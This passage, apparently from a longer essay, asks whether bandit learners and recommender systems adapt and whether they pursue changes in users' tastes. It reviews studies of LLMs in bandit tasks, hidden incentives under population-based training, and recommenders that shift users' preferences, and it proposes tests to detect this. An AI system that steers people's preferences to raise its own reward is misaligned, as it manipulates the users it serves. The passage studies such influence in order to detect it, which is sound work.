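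Prompt wording makes a large difference. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 had the lowest regret when explicitly prompted to explore, whereas models without that instruction often settled early on a poor arm. Training also helps. *When Greedy Wins* trained models on bandit problems until their regret was comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling, but found that training also biased them towards exploiting what they already knew. A low average regret can therefore hide some runs in which the model never recovers from a poor choice.

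*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for the question of agency. Three models chose among three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the prompt gave each arm's average so far. The arms' names were either random strings or words such as "Highest" and "Lowest", which sometimes matched the rewards and sometimes reversed their order. The table gives regret on a clothing-recommendation version of the task, from 0 for always picking the best arm to 1 for always picking the worst.

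| | Random strings | Matching ranks | Reversed ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB, which doesn't see the names, scores 0.15, and random choice would score 0.5. With random strings as names, Qwen does about as well as UCB, so it looks like a learner. With reversed names, the same weights and the same kind of input produce something close to "always A" in world 2. OLMo picked the worst arm essentially every time, and even with random strings it did little better than random choice. Negative rewards made the models explore much more than positive rewards did, although the gaps between the arms were the same.

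Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, and none of the three is a flagship model, so their results may not hold for language models in general. But the figures show that a frozen system can have access to the full record of its results and still not use it.

### What remains of the dispute

Most of the disagreement seems to come from switching between two meanings of "fixed policy". If it means any rule whose instructions stay the same, every learner is a fixed policy, and the policy view is true of learners by definition. That result is mostly uninformative, because this meaning doesn't distinguish "always A" from UCB. If a fixed policy is instead a map from the current visitor to a headline, the learner view's main argument, the swap test, still applies.

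The experiments count against one version of the learner view, that the agent must be whatever changes the weights. The weights of Wang and colleagues' network were fixed after training, yet its choices followed whichever arm was better in each new problem. Both Turner's critic and Kenton and colleagues had allowed for frozen policies of this kind. A site that ran this network on its front-end server would have its policy and its learner in the same file.

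The file would still need the clicks, which at MSN went to the logging service. If the visitor's response never got back to the server, the network would do no better than chance, as it did without its reward input.

A defender of weight updates can fairly object that frozen learners are narrow. Networks trained on mirror-image arms did worse when the arms were independent, and Wang and colleagues reset their network's internal state after each problem, so nothing it learned there lasted longer than 100 trials. Hand-written learners have limits too. UCB can't use a click on A as evidence against B, but the frozen network could.

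How long learning lasts also explains some apparently contradictory uses of words like "adapt". *OLIVIA* (2026), which adds a bandit learner to a frozen language model, states that the model's own scoring of actions can't adapt to feedback in deployment. Yet the scores depend on an internal state that seems to reflect the current episode's history, so the model could respond to a failure within an episode and still begin the next one with no record of it.

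### Feedback in the input

The important distinction may be whether a rule's input includes feedback on its own past choices. This criterion separates the small learner from "always A", whether or not any instructions change. Wang and colleagues' reward experiment supports it, because removing the feedback eliminated the learning.

As it stands, the criterion is too broad, because it can be met by any system whose earlier choices affect its input. A thermostat's input is the room temperature, which its own past choices have affected. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, a controller that steers a language model writing research software. It picks among 17 families of prompts using scores with hand-set weights, and each prompt changes the files that the controller reads next. Its developers compare it to a contextual bandit but point out that the scores are not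 learned. The controller's input describes the state of the project but doesn't record how well each kind of prompt has worked.

News recommenders are a harder test. MSN's context included the topics that logged-in visitors had clicked before, so even a policy frozen for five minutes had some feedback in its input. Suppose a frozen policy applies the repeat-or-switch rule to each visitor's own history. For a returning reader, it acts exactly as the small learner does, but it can't use one reader's responses to choose for another. If 500 readers with the same taste visit twice each, it averages 660 clicks in either world. The ideal player, which pools everyone's responses, averages more than 899.

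Omissions from the history can matter just as much. Suppose the record contains clicks but not the headlines that a reader ignored, and the frozen policy shows whatever the reader last clicked, or A if the record is empty. In world 2, a new reader sees A and probably ignores it, so the record stays empty and the reader sees A again. If the reader does click A, the policy still shows A. B never appears, and the policy behaves exactly like "always A" even though click history is its only input. It can't learn from its own choices, but it can learn from somebody else's. If an editor once put B on the page and the reader clicked it, the policy would show B next and do better.

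So the input has to record what the rule chose and how that turned out, including the failures, and the rule has to choose differently as a result. The language models with reversed names met the first condition and mostly failed the second. Together, the two conditions come close to the swap test, and they mainly explain how a rule with frozen instructions can pass it. The reversed learner still meets both conditions and passes the swap test, even though it drives clicks down.

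### Scrambling the history

A site could find out which part adapts by repeating the reward experiment on real readers. Engineers would freeze a policy that reads click history. They would give it the true history for half of the returning readers and, for each of the rest, the history of another reader chosen at random. They would then swap the ID numbers of two regular features, such as a sports column and a finance column.

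If the policy goes back to showing popular features only to readers whose history is real, the frozen policy itself is adapting to those readers and should count as a learner under the learner view. First-time visitors would be a useful comparison because the policy has no history for them. If their click rate recovers only after engineers turn retraining back on, the adaptation in their case comes from the update rule. If scrambling the history makes no difference for any reader, the policy was either ignoring it or using it only as a rough description of the reader, like age or location.

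Language models need a slightly different test. Researchers could give the arms neutral names, swap the payouts halfway through a long run, and count how many poor choices the model makes before it switches arms. None of these results would decide whether a frozen system that adapts should be called a policy or a learner, because that depends on the basis for distinguishing the two.

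## Whether the loop steers its users, and which part does the steering

In the examples so far, readers' tastes either stayed the same or changed for reasons unrelated to the site. Real headlines may also change their readers' tastes. Someone who sees sports stories every morning, for example, may come to like sports. To judge whether any part of the loop aims at such changes, it helps to see first how a bandit algorithm assigns credit.

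### Why a bandit is short-sighted

In reinforcement learning generally, a choice at time $t$ can earn credit for later rewards,

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. A standard bandit algorithm in effect sets $\gamma$ to zero. MSN's logging service waited ten minutes for a click and then closed the record. If a story made someone fonder of sports the following week, the extra clicks did reach the log, but they went to whatever was on screen at the time. The story that changed the reader's taste earned nothing for it.

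*Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) shows how badly a bandit algorithm can do when pulling one arm changes the others. In one example, which uses losses instead of rewards, two arms both start with a loss of 1. Each pull of arm 1 raises both losses by 1, while each pull of arm 2 raises its own loss by 2 and arm 1's by 1. The best plan is to pull only arm 1. Compared with that plan, $n$ pulls of arm 2 add $n(n-1)/2$ to the total loss, or 4,950 for 100 pulls. The loss-minimizing version of UCB keeps returning to arm 2 because it observes only the loss of the arm it pulls, so its estimate for arm 2 is out of date. The example has no noise, so more data wouldn't help.

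Sato and Ito's own algorithm does much better by allowing for the chance that an arm has improved since it was last observed. It handles the influence but doesn't plan to use it.

### Readers who come to like what they see

Suppose the site in the two-headline example has 1,000 regular readers, and each visit comes from one of them at random. At first they all prefer B, so the site is in world 2. Each time a reader who prefers B sees A, there is a 10% chance that they prefer A from then on, but seeing B doesn't change anyone's preference.

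If a share $s$ of the readers prefers A, its click rate is $0.1 + 0.8s$ and B's is $0.9 - 0.8s$. The small learner then shows A next with probability $0.1 + 0.8s$, whichever headline is on screen now, so the share grows on average by

$$\frac{0.1}{1{,}000}\,(1-s)(0.1+0.8s)$$

per visit. The table compares this with three rules that never learn.

| | Clicks per visit at the start | Visits until half prefer A | Clicks per visit in the long run |
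|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.90 | Never | 0.90 |
| Small learner | 0.82 | 25,600 | 0.82 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 13,900 | 0.50 |
| Always A | 0.10 | 6,900 | 0.90 |

The small learner turns world 2 into world 1. In world 2 it shows A on a tenth of visits, because readers sometimes ignore B. A few of the readers who see A come to like it, so A gets more clicks and the learner shows it more often.

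The shift doesn't raise the learner's click rate, which falls from 0.82 to 0.50 when the readers are evenly divided and then returns to 0.82. Over the whole shift, the learner gets about 11,600 fewer clicks than it would at a steady 0.82. Choosing by coin flip, without using clicks, converts half the readers in little more than half the time.

UCB would hardly shift these readers. Over 100,000 visits, its uncertainty bonus would make it show A about 35 times, enough to convert three or four people. But if the readers were evenly divided at the start, UCB could soon settle on A and convert nearly everyone. How far a learner shifts its readers therefore depends on how it explores, how the readers are divided at the start, and what reward it is given.

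### Side effects and pursued ends

Suppose readers who prefer A always click it, instead of 90% of the time. Converting every reader to A would then raise the long-run click rate. Always showing B gets 0.9 clicks per visit forever, while always showing A starts at 0.1 and approaches 1 as readers convert. Always showing A overtakes in total clicks after about 90,000 visits, so a planner who knew all this and expected a longer run would choose it over always showing B and accept the early losses.

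If the readers are made immune to influence, the planner switches to B because showing A no longer changes them, while the small learner keeps the same instructions. This is the swap test applied to how readers respond to influence instead of to click rates, and it distinguishes an end the system pursues from a side effect. Kenton and colleagues propose such adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

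The comparison has to use readers with the same current tastes. The small learner ends up showing A far more often on the site with influence than on the site without it, but only because more readers there now prefer A. Given the same mix of readers, it is equally likely to show A on both sites.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item changed slightly each time it was shown, in one direction if the user clicked and in the other if not. Every recommender picked five items at each of 5,000 steps. UCB and Thompson sampling both pushed the user's interests towards extremes, but Thompson sampling was faster. Even random recommendations did so, though slowly.

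The fastest was the recommender "Optimal Oracle", which ranked items by how strongly clicks reinforced interest in them. Another, "Oracle", ranked them by the user's current interest. If the reinforcement strengths changed but the current interests didn't, only Optimal Oracle would change its picks immediately. So only Optimal Oracle selects for influence, although both influenced users a lot in the simulation.

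### A recommender scored on predicted clicks

Cutting off credit after a few minutes doesn't rule out influence that raises the reward before then. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a safety proposal that one of them, Tom Everitt, made with other researchers. It addressed the worry that a recommender might push people towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. The proposal would score the recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, based on the user's opinions before they see the recommendation. Changing those opinions then has no direct effect on the score, so the recommender seems to have no incentive to do so.

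Whether that is right depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the site predicts clicks for a whole visit from a reader's earlier interests and the page's opening headline. In past data, readers who preferred B averaged 2 clicks when the page opened with A, because A drew many of them into its subject, and 1.5 when it opened with B. A predictor trained on these visits gives A the higher score, so the system shows A, even though the score has no term for persuasion.

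If A had not drawn anyone in, those readers might have made only 0.6 clicks after seeing it. A predictor trained on that data would favor B, and so would the system. So its policy depends on how people are influenced, even though it never observes their new opinions. Kenton and colleagues write that one can interpret this as influencing people in a goal-directed way.

The response depends on training. If readers became immune but the site kept its old predictor, the system would go on showing A. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's group probably had a different procedure in mind, in which predicted clicks don't depend on how people reacted to past recommendations. The original diagram fits both procedures, so it can't show whether the recommender has an incentive to influence people. Kenton's group concludes that such diagrams are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule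 depends on another mechanism.

### How selection brings in an incentive

A learner can be short-sighted while the process that chooses among learners is not. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this with small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as a change in readers' tastes. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would.

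In one test, learners repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracted half a point from the current step's reward and added a full point to the next step's. After a fixed deduction of half a point per step, constant cooperation averaged 0 and constant defection −0.5. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so the later point should not have affected their choices. They almost always defected, as intended, when trained alone with a standard method.

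Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20% at regular intervals. Each learner's learning rule and reward stayed the same, yet large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. The replacement step compares learners partly on rewards that their earlier choices made possible, so it can favor behavior that the learning rule would never have reinforced.

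Some cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time horizon wasn't the only cause. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperation is correlated with good rewards. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process unaffected by this correlation, cooperation appeared only if that process summed rewards over more than one step.

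The correlation can also mislead a single learner. In one experiment, Q-learning kept an average reward for each action and mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even though its discount factor was zero and there was no outer process. This happened only when the starting conditions were specially arranged. But bandit algorithms also keep averages, and when a site has shown A for months, it collects A's clicks from readers whom A has already won over. A's average then includes some of the benefit of that earlier influence, although the algorithm doesn't credit it to any individual showing.

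The company running the headline site could act as the outer process. In the version where readers who prefer A always click it, suppose the site can also tell what each reader currently prefers. The company tests two rules, each on its own 1,000 readers, who all prefer B at first. One rule always shows A, and the other shows each reader their current favorite. The company later keeps the rule with the higher click rate. After 10,000 visits, showing the current favorite leads by 90% to 67%. After 50,000, always showing A leads by 99% to 90%. Neither rule involves looking ahead, but a late comparison selects the one that changed its readers' preferences.

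If both rules served the same readers, with a coin flip at each visit deciding which rule to use, matching would never fall behind, because it would show A to everyone the other rule had converted and B to the rest. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, "context swapping", applies this principle by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next. In the cooperation test, it brought cooperation down to near the original level in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners.

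Their last experiment simulated news recommendation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of reader raised that type's interest in its subject, and readers came back more often when the site served their interests. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, with or without selection for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made accuracy rise faster and made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, selection produced more change above 60% accuracy and less below it.

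Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. The result held when the mix of readers shifted faster than their interests. Context swapping didn't help here, possibly because the copies of the environment diverged and needed different recommendations.

### Simulated users

Two years later, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the recommender made convenient. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

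| | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same choices, judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender pushed users strongly towards one region. They engaged more with what it showed them, but the choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. Since the users followed the same rules in both cases, the difference comes from the recommenders' training. The penalties lowered a recommender's score for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations.

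Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which long-run training would lead the recommender to act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and they say that not all real settings are like this. They also warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The work therefore shows what a recommender can do to users of a certain kind, but not how common such users are.

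How users respond to recommendations can matter as much as the recommender. In a theoretical model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks drifts towards the recommended opinion. A user who clicks less and less returns to their starting opinion, and one who adjusts their clicking can keep the drift within a chosen limit.

Simulations let researchers see preferences directly and replay the same users under a different algorithm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) both contrast them with online experiments, which capture real behavior but are limited by short observation periods and platform restrictions. A simulation can show that a short-sighted learner is able to influence its users, but the size of the effect depends on the simulation's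 assumptions.

### Measured users

The clearest recent field evidence comes from a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform, analyzed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). To discourage late-night viewing, the platform boosted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told people to get some sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use instead rose by 14.75% among the users who got the boost, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase in engagement lasted for several weeks after the boost ended.

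Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data for correcting the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender updated and kept serving related videos afterwards. The platform's staff had wanted less viewing, but what the recommender learned from their campaign led to more.

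On this account, unlike in the headline example, the campaign revealed tastes rather than creating them. The two are hard to tell apart from viewing records. But if the demand already existed, people should respond well to the first few videos, and those who had seen too few should respond most, whereas if exposure creates the taste, responses should start low and grow. Luo and colleagues cite changes in the feed, conversion rates and differences between users as evidence of learning by the recommender rather than simple persuasion or novelty.

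Because the boost was randomized, the experiment establishes that it raised usage. The experiment is weaker evidence about which part of the loop kept usage up, because users could have formed a habit that outlasted the boost. Giving another group the same boost with the recommender's updates switched off would distinguish the effect of habit from the effect of the updates.

Other platform studies show that experiments of this size are feasible. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week test on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, titles from one category appeared more often in the recommendations and a random selection of other titles appeared less often. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which the posts shown to treated users no longer depended on their preferences, while a control group kept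 the usual personalization. Comparing the two groups lets researchers see how people behave when the algorithm stops following their tastes.

Measuring real people's behavior can show whether a change in recommendations influences them, and by how much. But to test whether a learner pursues an end, we need to know what it would have done if those people had been harder to influence, and these measurements don't show that.

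### Whose shift it is

There is a good case for attributing the drift to the whole loop. In the headline example, the drift requires both the small learner and readers whose tastes can change. It doesn't occur if the readers are immune or if "always B" replaces the learner. If someone talked half the converted readers back into preferring B, the loop would convert them again, which is the kind of recovery that Flint requires of an optimizing system. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also show that a change outside the individual learner can alter how much drift occurs.

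But recovery is weak evidence of a goal. A site that chose headlines by coin flip would also win the readers back, because A persuades people and B doesn't. If B were the persuasive headline, the same software would lead everyone to prefer B. The small learner loses clicks while the shift happens, and its instructions don't change when readers become immune. The result can occur without any part of the loop, or anyone running it, having wanted it.

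For a plain bandit, both cases can be right, because the loop causes the drift as a side effect. The drift may still harm people. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't give a learner an incentive to preserve them.

The two cases differ when a policy's influence on users raises the score used to select it. This happens in Carroll and colleagues' long-run training, with the predictor trained on persuaded readers, and when the company keeps the winner of a late comparison. The policy on the server may do the persuading, but it is there because the training or selection process favored the results of that persuasion. That process is the part that would select a different policy if people couldn't be influenced, so it is the best candidate for the part that steers.

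### An intervention on a live site

A site could test for this by changing who benefits from a learner's influence. It could run, say, 40 copies of its learner and let 20 of them keep the same readers throughout. Every night, it would randomly reassign the other 20 copies' readers among those copies. This would also keep those copies' groups of readers similar, which might avoid the problem that made context swapping fail in the news simulation.

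Headlines could change people's tastes in both halves, but only learners in the first half would meet the same people again and benefit from the change. Everything else would be the same in both halves, including retraining and any replacement of weak learners with copies of strong ones. After several weeks, engineers would give all 40 policies the same recorded readers and compare their choices. To measure changes in taste separately, they would also show random headlines on a small share of visits and keep the results out of the training data.

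If the learners with permanent readers give up immediate clicks for headlines that change tastes more often than the other half do, the system is pursuing influence. Repeating the test without the replacement process would show whether selection among learners was responsible. If both halves make the same choices and tastes drift in both, the drift is a side effect with respect to later visits. A third set of readers, served by frozen policies, would show whether the drift continues without learning.

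Testing for influence that increases reward within a single visit, as with the predicted clicks, would need another change. On a random half of pages, editors could follow A with an article that counteracts its persuasion, then train a separate predictor on each half. If A's own click rate stayed the same but the system trained on the counteracted pages stopped opening with A, its earlier preference for A would have depended on the persuasion. Keeping the old predictor on some of those pages would show whether the change came from retraining.
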